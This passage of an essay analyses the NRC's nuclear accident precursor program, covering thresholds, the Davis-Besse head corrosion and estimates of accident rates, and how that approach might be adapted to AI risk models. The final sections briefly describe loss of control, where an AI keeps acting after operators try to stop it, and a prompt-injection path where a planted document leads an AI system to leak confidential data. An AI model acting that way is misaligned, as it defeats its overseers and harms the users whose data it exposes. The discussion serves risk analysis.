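| Davis-Besse, 2002: damaged reactor vessel head and other faults | 6,000 | Significant |
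| Wolf Creek, 2012: loss of outside power | 500 | Important |
| Oyster Creek, 2012: loss of outside power | 50 | Precursor |
| Catawba 1, 2012: trip after a pump cable fault | 9 | Precursor |
| Waterford, 2024: transformer fire | 6 | Below the plant's threshold |

The Browns Ferry fire began on 22 March 1975, when an engineer at the Alabama plant used a candle to look for air leaks around a seal in a firewall. The fire spread along the cables that controlled Units 1 and 2. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the power of the core. They shut the reactor down by hand and cooled it by opening relief valves remotely and using a pump from the ordinary water supply and the pumps that serve the control rods. The NRC gives the event a CCDP of 0.4, which means it estimates a 40 percent chance that the core would have been damaged. Apart from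 Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list because the core was damaged, no event since has scored higher.

The most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002, where inspections revealed cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel head. The analysts also included possible faults in the emergency cooling. A target of zero significant precursors has therefore been easy to meet for more than two decades, and a measure that stays at zero gives little sign of whether safety is changing.

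The next level down, important precursors, showed a cluster that was not visible in the total or in the count of significant precursors. Only one important precursor occurred from 2003 to 2009, but seven occurred from 2010 to 2012. The NRC found this increase statistically significant, while the count of all precursors showed no trend over the same ten years. The staff did not consider the increase significant for the industry as a whole, and the number later fell, with only two important precursors from 2015 to 2024.

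### Where one in a million comes from

The NRC states the threshold of one in a million in its program description, its annual report and its public page, but does not derive it in any of them. It gives practical reasons instead. It says the higher, plant-specific threshold for initiating events ensures that analysts study the more safety-significant events. When the Commission moved the program to its research office in 1998, it told the office to "not expend scarce resources on those operational incidents that are not risk significant". Saving resources is a reason to have a threshold, but it does not explain why the threshold is one in a million rather than three in a million.

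The threshold is easier to judge against a reactor's ordinary risk. The NRC added up the probabilities of all precursors from 2003 to 2012 and divided by the years of reactor operation. The result was on the order of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, in line with the core damage frequencies in the plants' risk models. At a plant with exactly that yearly risk, an event at the threshold adds about a tenth of a year's normal risk, or about five weeks' worth. An important precursor adds at least ten years' worth, and a significant precursor at least a hundred. The ratio of the threshold to yearly risk would be easier to apply to another technology than the threshold itself.

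A plant can reach the threshold quickly when two faults coincide. The NRC staff ran a simple calculation for two plants with a diesel generator and a cooling-water pump in the other train out of service at the same time. They found that three days in this condition could be enough to move the result out of the green range.

The agency's wider safety policy contains similar numbers, but they apply to different quantities. Its 1986 safety goals limit the risk of death for people who live near a plant, and the NRC uses a total core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a supporting benchmark. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers changes that operators propose to their plants. It treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small, and the NRC normally refuses increases above 1 in 100,000 per year. These two limits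 match the bottom and top of the white range. The precursor threshold cannot have come from the guide, because the ASP program had already applied one in a million to the events of 1987. The number may have seemed natural in both cases because it is one percent of the benchmark for total core damage frequency, but that is a guess.

The guide also limits a lasting rise in yearly frequency, while the precursor threshold applies to the probability added by a single event. A fault that raises the frequency by ten in a million per year but lasts only five weeks adds about one in a million to the probability. The two measures give the same number only when the fault lasts a full year. NRC documents use both. In 2013 the staff defined a white finding as a rise in yearly frequency, and in 2025 they defined it as a rise in probability. If a definition gives a threshold without specifying the measure,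 whether a short, severe fault counts will depend on how the reader interprets the threshold.

### Moving the threshold tenfold

The 145 precursors of 1984 to 1986 make a good test because the program chose them without a numerical threshold. Sattison gives their distribution, so one can count how many would have qualified at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Events that qualify | Share of the 145 |
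|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 76% |
| 1 in a million | 92 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63 | 43% |

Raising the threshold from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 would have removed 29 of the 92 events, nearly a third. Lowering it to 1 in 10 million would have added at least 18, about a fifth. The 18 is a minimum because reviewers had already discarded most reports without calculating a probability, and some of those events would probably have passed the lower threshold. These counts are based on the same threshold for every event, and some of the 92 might not qualify under today's plant-specific rule.

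Events near the threshold contribute very little to the total risk. The CCDPs of the five most serious events of those three years add up to about 0.018, more than half of it from the loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985. The 29 events between one in a million and one in 100,000 add up to at most 0.00029, less than 2 percent of the total for those five. The 18 events in the next band down add at most a tenth of one percent. A regulator who wanted only to estimate the industry's total risk could move the threshold tenfold in either direction with little effect on the estimate.

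Raising the threshold tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, would give a regulator less early warning. In 2024 it would have left at most one of the ten precursors. Nine were below 1 in 100,000, and the NRC had not finished grading the tenth, Waterford's generator failure, when it published the list. The recent rise in generator failures would have been much harder to see. The loss varies from year to year and is greatest in quiet years, when there are only small events to learn from. In fiscal year 2012 the same change would have removed only three of eight precursors, and from 1987 to 1997 it would have removed 87 of the 232 in Sattison's table.

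Lowering the threshold would take more of analysts' time. They finished analyzing the Waterford fire within two days of starting, because a simple calculation was enough. A detailed analysis of two faulty steam relief valves at South Texas 1 took almost six weeks from assignment to completion, and the result was below the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, analysts could not dismiss as many events easily with worst-case assumptions, so they would need to analyze more of them in detail.

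The extra results would also be less reliable. In the invented plant described earlier, changing two assumptions cut the result for the generator outage by a factor of about five. When ordinary judgments matter that much, whether an event passes a very low threshold depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions. A threshold of one in a million has the same problem, but it at least lets the NRC concentrate its reviews on a few dozen candidates a year.

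There is little evidence about missed warnings. When the NRC designed its current inspection system in the late 1990s, the staff tested the screening questions on the precursors from 1996. The NRC reports that all 13 that occurred while a reactor was running passed through to a detailed evaluation. This is some evidence that quick written screening does not discard events above the threshold. The test cannot show whether events below the threshold deserved attention, because the staff tested only events above it. They have not repeated the test, because they judge that the questions have not changed enough to need it.

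Under its latest overhaul of reactor inspections, the NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance, although operators must still correct every violation. This could cause the ASP program to miss overlapping outages, which its analysts find partly through inspection reports. Analyzing small events briefly is therefore a safer way to save money than not recording them.

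## Checking the calculation against missing hazards and real accidents

A precursor calculation can go wrong even if plants report every event and the regulator sets a sensible threshold. The risk model may leave out a hazard, and its results will look normal until someone finds a fault the model doesn't include. Or the model may include the right hazards but give them probabilities that are too high or too low. Adding up the precursors' conditional probabilities should then predict more or fewer accidents than actually happen, although the difference can take centuries to show.

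### A hole in the reactor head

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a football in the reactor vessel's head, its steel lid, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Nozzles for the control rod mechanisms run through the head, and an inspection the month before had found three of them cracked and leaking. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had corroded the steel around one nozzle down to the vessel's stainless steel lining, leaving only the lining to hold back the reactor's pressure over about 16.5 square inches. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) cites the owner's conclusion that the crack in that nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years.

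The owner found two more faults while the plant was shut. After a leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to a sump in the containment building and recirculate the spilled water. In September the owner found that debris, and paint not proven to withstand an accident, could have blocked the screen over the sump, which both trains of emergency cooling depend on. In October it found that debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure injection pumps, because the water they pump lubricates their bearings. If the lining had burst, the plant might not have been able to keep the core cool.

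### A model with no place for corrosion

The NRC's model of Davis-Besse treated a leak of reactor coolant as an initiating event with a fixed frequency. It assumed 5 small leaks in 10,000 years, 4 medium ones in 100,000 years and 5 large ones in a million years. It had no entry for a corroded vessel head. An analyst can mark a broken generator as failed in the model, but the head had not failed, and nobody had statistics on heads in that condition.

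The NRC did know about the corrosion mechanism. The GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported in 2004 that French plants had identified the problem during the previous decade. The NRC concluded in a December 1994 memo that water leaking through a crack could corrode the head. It did not consider this urgent because some analyses indicated that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head, which is about how long the crack at Davis-Besse leaked.

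In late 2001, the NRC let the plant run seven weeks longer than it had first proposed. It estimated the added probability of core damage at about 5 in a million. The estimate covered only cracks running around a nozzle, which could let the reactor's pressure eject the nozzle. Consultants to the GAO judged the estimate too small, mainly because it ignored corrosion. No one had calculated its margin of error, which the consultants thought would have made the estimate of questionable value. NRC officials disputed having used this figure.

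The precursor analysts later calculated the risk from the cracked nozzles alone over six weeks and got 6 in a million, so the NRC's original arithmetic was about right. Over a full year, the nozzles alone added 50 in a million. The damaged head, which the NRC had missed, would have added 600 in a million over the same year, 12 times as much, even if the sump and pumps had been sound.

### What the analysts added

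No initiating event had occurred, so the analysts calculated a ΔCDP and capped the exposure time at one year. They first needed the probability that the head would have burst during that year. Researchers at Oak Ridge asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year before its discovery and how long ago the flaw had started. The researchers then simulated many combinations of starting size and growth rate, and compared each resulting cavity with the strength of the metal.

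In the best-estimate case, the head survived about 80 percent of the time. There was a small leak in 17 percent of cases, a medium leak in 0.5 percent and a large leak in 2.6 percent. The analysts added another 1 percent to the medium leaks for an ejected nozzle. A large leak was about 5,000 times as likely as in the standard model. The real head had held, but the analysts treated its condition at the time of discovery as uncertain. For the same reason, they give a generator that worked some chance of failing.

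They made three further changes to the model:

- They replaced the single failure probability for the sump, 5 in 100,000, with one for each size of leak. For a large leak, the evidence on debris supported anything from 0.1 to 0.4, and they used the geometric mean, 0.2. They also allowed some chance that the pumps would keep working with a blocked screen, but gave the operators no credit for clearing it.
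- They set the high-pressure pumps to certain failure whenever they drew water from the sump after a small or medium leak, because tests had shown that even a little fiber would destroy them.
- They added paths in which an ordinary disturbance raises the reactor's pressure and bursts the lining. They calculated a probability of about 2 in 10,000 for this, then raised it tenfold because they had no evidence for the bell curve they had assumed.

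The main paths to core damage can be reproduced from the published inputs:

| Path to core damage | Calculation | Chances in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Large leak, sump blocked, pumps stop | 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Large leak, operators fail to switch to the sump | 0.026 × 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Medium leak, operators fail to cool the reactor quickly, high-pressure pumps fail | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Medium leak, sump blocked, pumps stop | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
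| Small leak, operators fail to cool the reactor, high-pressure pumps fail | 0.17 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.2 |

Adding the remaining paths brings the total to 6.2 in 1,000. Subtracting the plant's normal risk for a year, about 0.06 in 1,000, leaves the published ΔCDP of 6 in 1,000. Baranowsky (2004), in *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review*, counted 18 events since 1979 that would qualify as significant precursors, only four of which had a higher probability than this one.

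Most of the risk came from the combination of faults. With normal leak frequencies, the sump problem alone would have added about 1 in a million and the pump problem about 3 in a million. Together with the 600 in a million for the damaged head, these add up to only about a tenth of the combined result. Inspectors, who grade each fault separately, issued one red, one yellow and one white finding, and none of these grades reflected the combined risk.

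The analysts could not calculate a standard margin of error, so they varied the main assumptions one at a time. Different assumptions about the metal gave results from about 2 to 30 in 1,000. The result was 2 in 1,000 if the sump was as reliable as the old model assumed, and as much as 40 in 1,000 if the sump was certain to fail. Every case that included all the faults stayed above 1 in 1,000, the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification was more certain than the exact probability. But the analysts did not test whether other experts would have given different answers about the cavity.

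The final analysis of Davis-Besse is dated 31 January 2005, almost three years after the discovery. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) gives a normal target of 4 to 12 months, with extra time for a first-of-its-kind event that needs new models. The staff had completed a preliminary analysis of a more familiar kind of event, a loss of outside power at Palo Verde in Arizona, in less than two months. It was clear without the calculation that Davis-Besse had to stay shut, but when a decision does depend on the probability of a new kind of event, a regulator may have to make it before anyone can calculate that probability.

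### A wrong number that did not show

The old model included the sump, but with a probability that nobody had examined closely. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a blocked sump at 1 in a million, with "no significant explanation provided", as the NRC analysts noted. Later models of all pressurized-water reactors, the type at Davis-Besse, used 5 in 100,000, a figure from a 1989 study of one plant. A 2002 study for the NRC examined 69 plants and, for 53 of them, rated a blocked sump "very likely" after a large leak.

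At Davis-Besse, the analysts raised the baseline probability of a blocked sump after a large leak from 5 in 100,000 to 0.6. With an intact head, this and similar changes for smaller leaks increased the plant's yearly core damage frequency by only about 10 percent, because large leaks are rare. With the corroded head, using the new best estimate instead of the old sump figure changed the result threefold. An error in one barrier's probability can go unnoticed while another barrier is strong. Comparing the plant's total risk with experience would not have revealed the sump error.

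### Events that analysts set aside

The program has a partial record of what its models could not handle. From 1988, its reports listed the potentially significant events that analysts could not measure, and Sattison gives the yearly counts:

| Year | Precursors | Events set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 |
| 1993 | 16 | 19 |
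| 1994 | 9 | 12 |
| 1995 | 10 | 1 |
| 1996 | 14 | 2 |
| 1997 | 5 | 0 |

In the first five of these years, the analysts counted 146 precursors and set aside another 204 events, which added nothing to any estimate of risk. Many of the 204 may have been trivial, but nobody could tell without a calculation.

The models introduced for the 1994 events had fault trees for individual plants and covered more initiating events, which probably explains part of the fall to one event in 1995. It cannot explain all of it, because the count had already dropped from 51 to 19 in 1993, under the old models. Sattison argues that a risk model may be inadequate if analysts cannot map noteworthy events onto it. Counting such events is therefore an easy way to check any model, including a new one for another technology. But it reveals only omissions that have already produced an event, so nothing at Davis-Besse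 would have appeared in the table before 2002.

The NRC now allows its analysts to rule out an event that they cannot easily quantify if other considerations show that the risk is minimal. The analysts publish their reasons, but the decisions depend on their judgment.

### Earthquakes, wind and fire

For most of the program's history, analysts left out earthquakes, storms, floods and fires when they calculated the risk of a broken pump or generator. They included these hazards only if one had shut down the reactor, or if the fault was in something like a fire barrier. Reyes reported in 2004 that the staff had begun to add fires, floods and earthquakes to the models. According to the NRC, every plant's model included earthquakes by December 2017 and high winds by 2020. In July 2024, most models still lacked fires and floods that start inside the plant.

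When the calculation leaves out a hazard, the analyst looks for other evidence, such as the plant's own fire study, and judges whether the hazard would probably push the result over the threshold. Some of the available studies date from the mid-1990s. The gap for fire is surprising because the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry has the highest conditional probability of any event in the program except Three Mile Island.

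These additions also make old and new results hard to compare. The same generator failure can have a higher ΔCDP in 2021 than in 2016 because the later model includes earthquakes and hurricanes. The older figure was too low, but a reader could not have known that from the figure alone.

Outsiders have questioned how quickly the NRC closes such gaps. After Davis-Besse, an NRC task force recommended that the agency evaluate its methods for analyzing passive components, such as reactor vessels, which do their job without starting or moving. The GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had postponed this work indefinitely for lack of resources. The GAO was examining the decision to let the plant keep running and did not review the precursor program. But the decision and the program used the same kind of model, so a weakness in handling corroded vessels affects both.

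Sattison criticizes the precursor program for a different omission, its neglect of how often each kind of event occurs. He writes that the urgency after Three Mile Island led the program to focus on how close each event came to core damage. When the threshold applies to single events, a fault with a one-in-two-million chance of leading to core damage never counts as a precursor, even if it happens every month.

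### From precursors to an accident rate

A period's precursors also yield an estimate of how often accidents should happen, with reactor-years meaning the combined operating time of all the reactors:

Estimated accident frequency = sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

Sattison reports that the program used this method to estimate 23 severe core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 per 10,000, about 14 times lower.

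American reactors ran for roughly 430 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979 and about 140 in the next two years. The estimates therefore imply about one accident in the first period and 0.02 in the second. There was one accident in the first period, at Three Mile Island, and none in the second.

The match for the first period is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate includes the accident itself. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), a review of the 1982 study, lists Three Mile Island among the events that ranked as more significant. An accident entered with a probability of 1 alone contributes 1/430, or 2.3 per 1,000, to the estimate.

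A fairer test leaves out the accident and uses only the near-accidents to estimate how many accidents to expect. The NRC's probabilities for Browns Ferry (0.4), Rancho Seco (0.3), Kewaunee (0.03) and Davis-Besse in December 1977 (0.03) add up to 0.76 expected accidents, or 1.8 per 1,000 reactor-years, and one accident happened. The agreement is good, but a single accident is weak evidence. At 95 percent confidence, one accident in 430 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate from about 0.06 to 13 per 1,000 reactor-years.

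The record since then is a stronger test. American reactors ran for about 4,500 reactor-years from 1980 to 2024 without another core damage accident. The table compares that record with the program's two early estimates and with its sum for 2003 to 2012, which was on the order of 1 in 100,000.

| Accident rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected, 1980–2024 | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
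| 2.3 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 96% |

The rate estimated for the 1970s cannot have continued. Either reactors became much safer or the estimate was too high, and the record cannot show which. It also cannot show which of the two lower rates is right, although they differ by a factor of 16. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below that would require about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take more than 300 years with the present number of American reactors.

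Engineers can test the parts of the model much sooner, because pumps fail and plants lose outside power often enough to provide statistics. Basin and colleagues found that most of the failure rates and event frequencies in the 1982 study agreed with those of the Reactor Safety Study to within a factor of ten. But the model can still omit a path to core damage even if the figures for its parts are good, as the corroded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse showed.

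### A few events carry the total

The sum of the probabilities depends on very few events. In the NRC figures for 2015 to 2024, two of the 74 precursors account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so each of the two contributes, on average, as much as 67 of the others combined. If one of the two had not happened, the estimate for the decade would have been about a third lower, even if operators had run their reactors no more safely.

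The same effect may explain much of the sharp fall after 1979. Sattison reports that analysts attributed the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. But three events, at Browns Ferry, Rancho Seco and Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the earlier estimate. If such events kept occurring at the rate of three in 430 reactor-years, the chance of none in the next 140 would be more than one in three. Without those three, the Kewaunee and Davis-Besse events alone would give about 1.4 in 10,000 for the 1970s, close to the estimate for 1980 and 1981. Safety probably improved after Three Mile Island, but two years without a comparable event were not enough to prove it.

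### The dispute over the 1982 estimate

The nuclear industry objected strongly to the first estimate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, wrote a critical review, and the Electric Power Research Institute hosted a two-day workshop on the study in early 1983. William Cottrell summarized the complaints in his preface to the July 1984 sequel to Minarick and Kukielka's study. Companies mainly objected that the standard event trees overlooked plant-specific features that made some events less serious. Other reviewers complained that the study gave no margin of error, mixed observed statistics with conditional probabilities, and had no clear objectives.

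Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, the firm that had done much of the original study, so their review was hardly independent. They still conceded that the study had averaged failure rates over both American reactor designs, and that these averages described no particular plant. They also acknowledged that repairs and design changes after each event had altered the plants, so old failure rates might not apply to the future. The study itself had warned against using its estimate for prediction. Basin and colleagues defended the ranking of the events as reasonable but advised readers to treat the accident frequency as a "semi-quantitative indicator". They thought that comparing it with the calculated risk of a single plant had no meaning in itself.

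Some of the inputs were guesses. The analysts assumed a 90 percent chance that staff would correct a failure if they could easily do so from the control room, and a 50 percent chance if they had to repair the equipment where it stood.

The program responded partly by changing its methods. For the 1980 and 1981 events, it sent a draft list to every affected company, and more than 80 percent replied. The analysts used the replies to add some events and remove others. The sequel included chapters on uncertainty and on the effect of changing the assumptions, and it discussed possible causes of overestimates and underestimates. Three outside experts, including Norman Rasmussen, who had led the Reactor Safety Study, essentially agreed with it. Cottrell admitted that the objectives of the first report had been "rather vague".

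The companies were right about the event trees, and the program effectively conceded this when it later moved to models of individual plants. But standard trees can also miss features that make an event more dangerous, and the companies had little reason to point those out. In the sequel's foreword, the NRC's director of risk analysis warned readers to interpret the data with great caution because severe events were so rare. The reports on 1984, 1985 and 1986 avoided the most disputed step, calculating an average accident frequency, and gave only the distribution of probabilities.

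### Counting the same accident twice

Even with a perfect model, the sum can be too high. Suppose an accident happens only if a plant loses feedwater while its backup system is out of service. Suppose also that each plant loses feedwater once in ten years and that its backup is out of service 1 percent of the time. Over 1,000 reactor-years, there are 100 losses of feedwater, and on average one happens while the backup is out of service. The true rate is therefore one accident per 1,000 reactor-years.

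An analyst who gives each of the 100 losses of feedwater a conditional probability of 0.01 gets the correct sum of 1. But the backup is also out of service for a total of 10 reactor-years, and each outage is a degraded condition. With one loss of feedwater expected every ten reactor-years, the outages add another 10 × 0.1 = 1. The sum is now 2 because the analyst has counted the same possible accident twice, once as a loss of feedwater when the backup might be out and once as a backup outage when feedwater might be lost. If the accident happens and is listed with a probability of 1, the sum rises to almost 3.

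Vicki Bier, Lee Abramson, Mohammad Modarres and other specialists in risk and statistics worked on this kind of estimate in the 1990s. In the simple example, the analyst can avoid the error by adding only the initiating events or only the degraded conditions. But in a real plant many paths overlap, and leaving out half the events discards information. The analyst can instead use the events only to improve the estimate of each step in the model, then calculate the accident frequency once from the whole model.

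The NRC's rules prevent only some of this double counting. When a shutdown coincides with a degraded condition, the NRC keeps only the higher result. This prevents double counting within one event, but not between a loss of outside power at one plant and a broken generator at another. The plant-specific threshold also reduces double counting by excluding most routine shutdowns from the sum.

The 1982 study also used the same reports to identify precursors and to calculate failure rates. An unlucky decade therefore raised both the number of precursors and the probability assigned to each one.

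Double counting distorts the accident rate but leaves the conditional probability of a single event unchanged. A regulator who only wants to know whether an event passes a threshold can therefore ignore double counting. A missing hazard matters more to that regulator, because it can put a dangerous event below the threshold or keep the event out of the calculation.

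## Building a risk model that connects AI events to catastrophe

A regulator who wants to define AI precursors by probability needs a risk model with five features. The NRC's reactor models have all of them:

- a defined end state, so that everyone calculates the probability of the same outcome
- a list of paths to the end state, with the barriers on each path
- a probability for every step, with a stated basis such as test results, incident records or expert judgment
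- a place on the paths where an analyst can enter an observed event and recalculate
- review by people who did not build the model

To define precursors, an analyst needs a risk model that can be recalculated for a particular event. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system and does nothing there, the analyst has to be able to mark the failed barriers as failed, leave the others at their usual probabilities and work out the new probability of catastrophe. An estimate of the yearly harm from AI could be sound and still not allow this.

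AI companies mostly use a different approach. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that companies had published for cyber attacks. Most describe an ability, such as automating an attack from start to finish, and the company adds safeguards if a test shows that a model has it. A model can cross such a threshold without any dangerous event occurring, and models well below the threshold can still be involved in one.

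Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to estimate the risk itself. Members of all three later helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Its criticisms of AI risk models therefore come largely from people who build such models.

### Choosing the end state

The obvious end state is mass harm to the public. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, divide harm into six bands, each with a minimum number of deaths or an equivalent financial loss:

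| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The printed minimum of $40 billion for the fourth band, "devastating", may be a mistake, so it is worth checking before reusing these bands. Four of the other five bands equate one death with $10 million, which would put the minimum for "devastating" at $400 billion, and the paper gives losses of $500 billion as an example of that band.

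Legislators care about public harm (California's law on advanced AI, for instance, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), and a risk model that ends in public harm covers every path by which AI could cause it. But the last steps on those paths depend on what attackers want, how well their targets defend themselves and how society reacts. An AI developer knows little about any of these, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check the model's probabilities against.

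Core damage comes earlier than harm to people, and can occur without hurting anyone. The NRC can calculate the probability of core damage from a plant's equipment and crew, without estimating the wind direction or how many people live nearby. It is a useful end state because almost every path from a fault in a running reactor to a large release of radiation passes through it.

One AI counterpart would be the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Another counterpart would be loss of control, in which a system keeps acting after its operators have tried to stop or correct it. Either would usually happen on computers that a company monitors. Engineers could list the barriers, such as access controls and shutdown procedures, and test how often they fail.

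But many paths to catastrophe involve neither model theft nor loss of control. A criminal can misuse a model through its ordinary interface. The danger of a theft also changes over time, because stealing a model adds little danger if a similar one is free. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found freely downloadable models only slightly behind closed ones. Loss of control is hard to define, because someone must decide how long a system has to resist correction, and with what powers, before control counts as lost.

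A regulator could also choose a state just short of the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues include such a stage in the paths they describe, with examples like the infiltration of power grid controls or a breach of biosecurity containment. Meta's threshold for cyber attacks refers to a similar outcome, a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. These states are observable and closer to public harm than a theft of model weights. But each covers only one kind of catastrophe, so a regulator would need several end states and a model for each.

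The choice also affects the threshold. If every path to catastrophe passed through the earlier state, then:

P(catastrophe | event) = P(earlier state | event) × P(catastrophe | earlier state)

Suppose that one in 1,000 thefts of model weights led to catastrophe. An event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to theft would then have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe. A regulator who copied the NRC's one-in-a-million threshold but applied it to theft would count events with as little as a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to catastrophe. An earlier end state, such as theft, is still probably the better choice for defining precursors, because engineers can examine the barriers before it. The regulator would have to estimate separately how often that state leads to catastrophe.

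### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Reactor analysts start from components with known failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Assessors therefore start by cataloging the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. They take each property in turn, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and look for new ways that harm could result. They consider harm from competence as well as from error, since a system that plans an attack well has not malfunctioned the way a broken pump has.

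For each hazard, the assessors write out a path. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system stores it, and later, while answering a routine question, it retrieves the document and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can trace such a path forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They then estimate each step given the one before:

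P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The estimates can come from benchmarks, past incidents, theory or expert judgment. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, the assessor considers how closely the test resembled real use, then uses the result as partial evidence for the matching step. The assessor also records the reasons and assumptions behind each estimate.

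The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide. The NRC's threshold of one in a million falls exactly on a boundary between two bands, so a regulator could apply it directly. At the bottom of the scale, no band covers likelihoods between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

A table then combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. These levels are too coarse to identify precursors. A globally catastrophic outcome gets level 7 at any probability between one in a million and one in 10,000, so an event could make catastrophe almost a hundred times as likely without changing the level. A precursor definition would therefore have to use the probability of each path.

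The framework is also designed to produce high estimates. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest estimate, and the summary shows the highest risk level in each category. This reduces the chance of missing a danger, but more events would meet the same threshold than at the NRC, whose analysts use worst-case assumptions mainly to dismiss events quickly.

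An analyst could enter an observed event by setting the probability of each step that had already happened to 1 and multiplying the probabilities of the remaining steps. Wisakanto and colleagues list the discovery of a new exploit among the reasons to repeat an assessment. The harder problem is that each team writes its own paths, so one team's paths may include the event and another's may not. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible, and in 2025 their workbook was an early version in its first user tests. They still consider order-of-magnitude estimates with written reasons a better basis for decisions than "purely qualitative statements of 'plausibility'", which is a fair criticism of definitions like the OECD's.

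### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

The research organization SaferAI has gone further towards actual numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model has the same form:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

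The team estimated each attack's probability of success by dividing the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 kinds of action that attackers take, such as gaining access or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded.

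One model covers ransomware attacks on small firms. The team estimated that, without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total loss of $102 million a year. The team explains the basis for every figure, so a reader can see which ones are weak. For example, it assumed that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, based on two sources, but the figure in a third source was 56 percent.

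The team then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had AI of a given ability. It measured ability with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Some factors are only loosely related to the benchmark used for them. For example, the team used Cybench for ransom negotiation because it includes cryptography tasks, but acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for that step.

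| AI available to ransomware groups | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Systems that solve the benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

AI systems have improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row probably describes current attackers better. In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's results varied by a factor of 20, from 2 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000, when analysts changed one assumption at a time.

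The percentiles describe the estimators' uncertainty about the average yearly loss. They do not mean that there is a 5 percent chance of losing more than $1.75 billion in a given year. Murray and colleagues suggest modeling rare, very large losses separately, and a precursor definition would need that separate model. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Most of the nine scenarios are ordinary crime. The closest to a catastrophe is an attack by a state-level group that wants to be able to cut off a large part of the US power grid. An analyst who learned that attackers had completed the early steps of such an attack could set the probabilities of those steps to 1 and multiply the remaining probabilities. Other kinds of evidence are harder to use. According to the paper, the model "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as calculating how likely one step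 is to succeed given that another has.

A bigger obstacle is that the risk models leave out the AI developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because reports showed that people could still get around the safeguards of leading AI models. If a safeguard fails, the calculated risk stays the same, since the risk model already assumes the failure. They say that adding a factor for the probability that attackers get unrestricted access would solve this. Until someone adds it, the risk models cannot measure how close a safeguard failure came to causing harm. The risk models also leave out any improvement in the victims' defenses.

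### How far the experts disagreed

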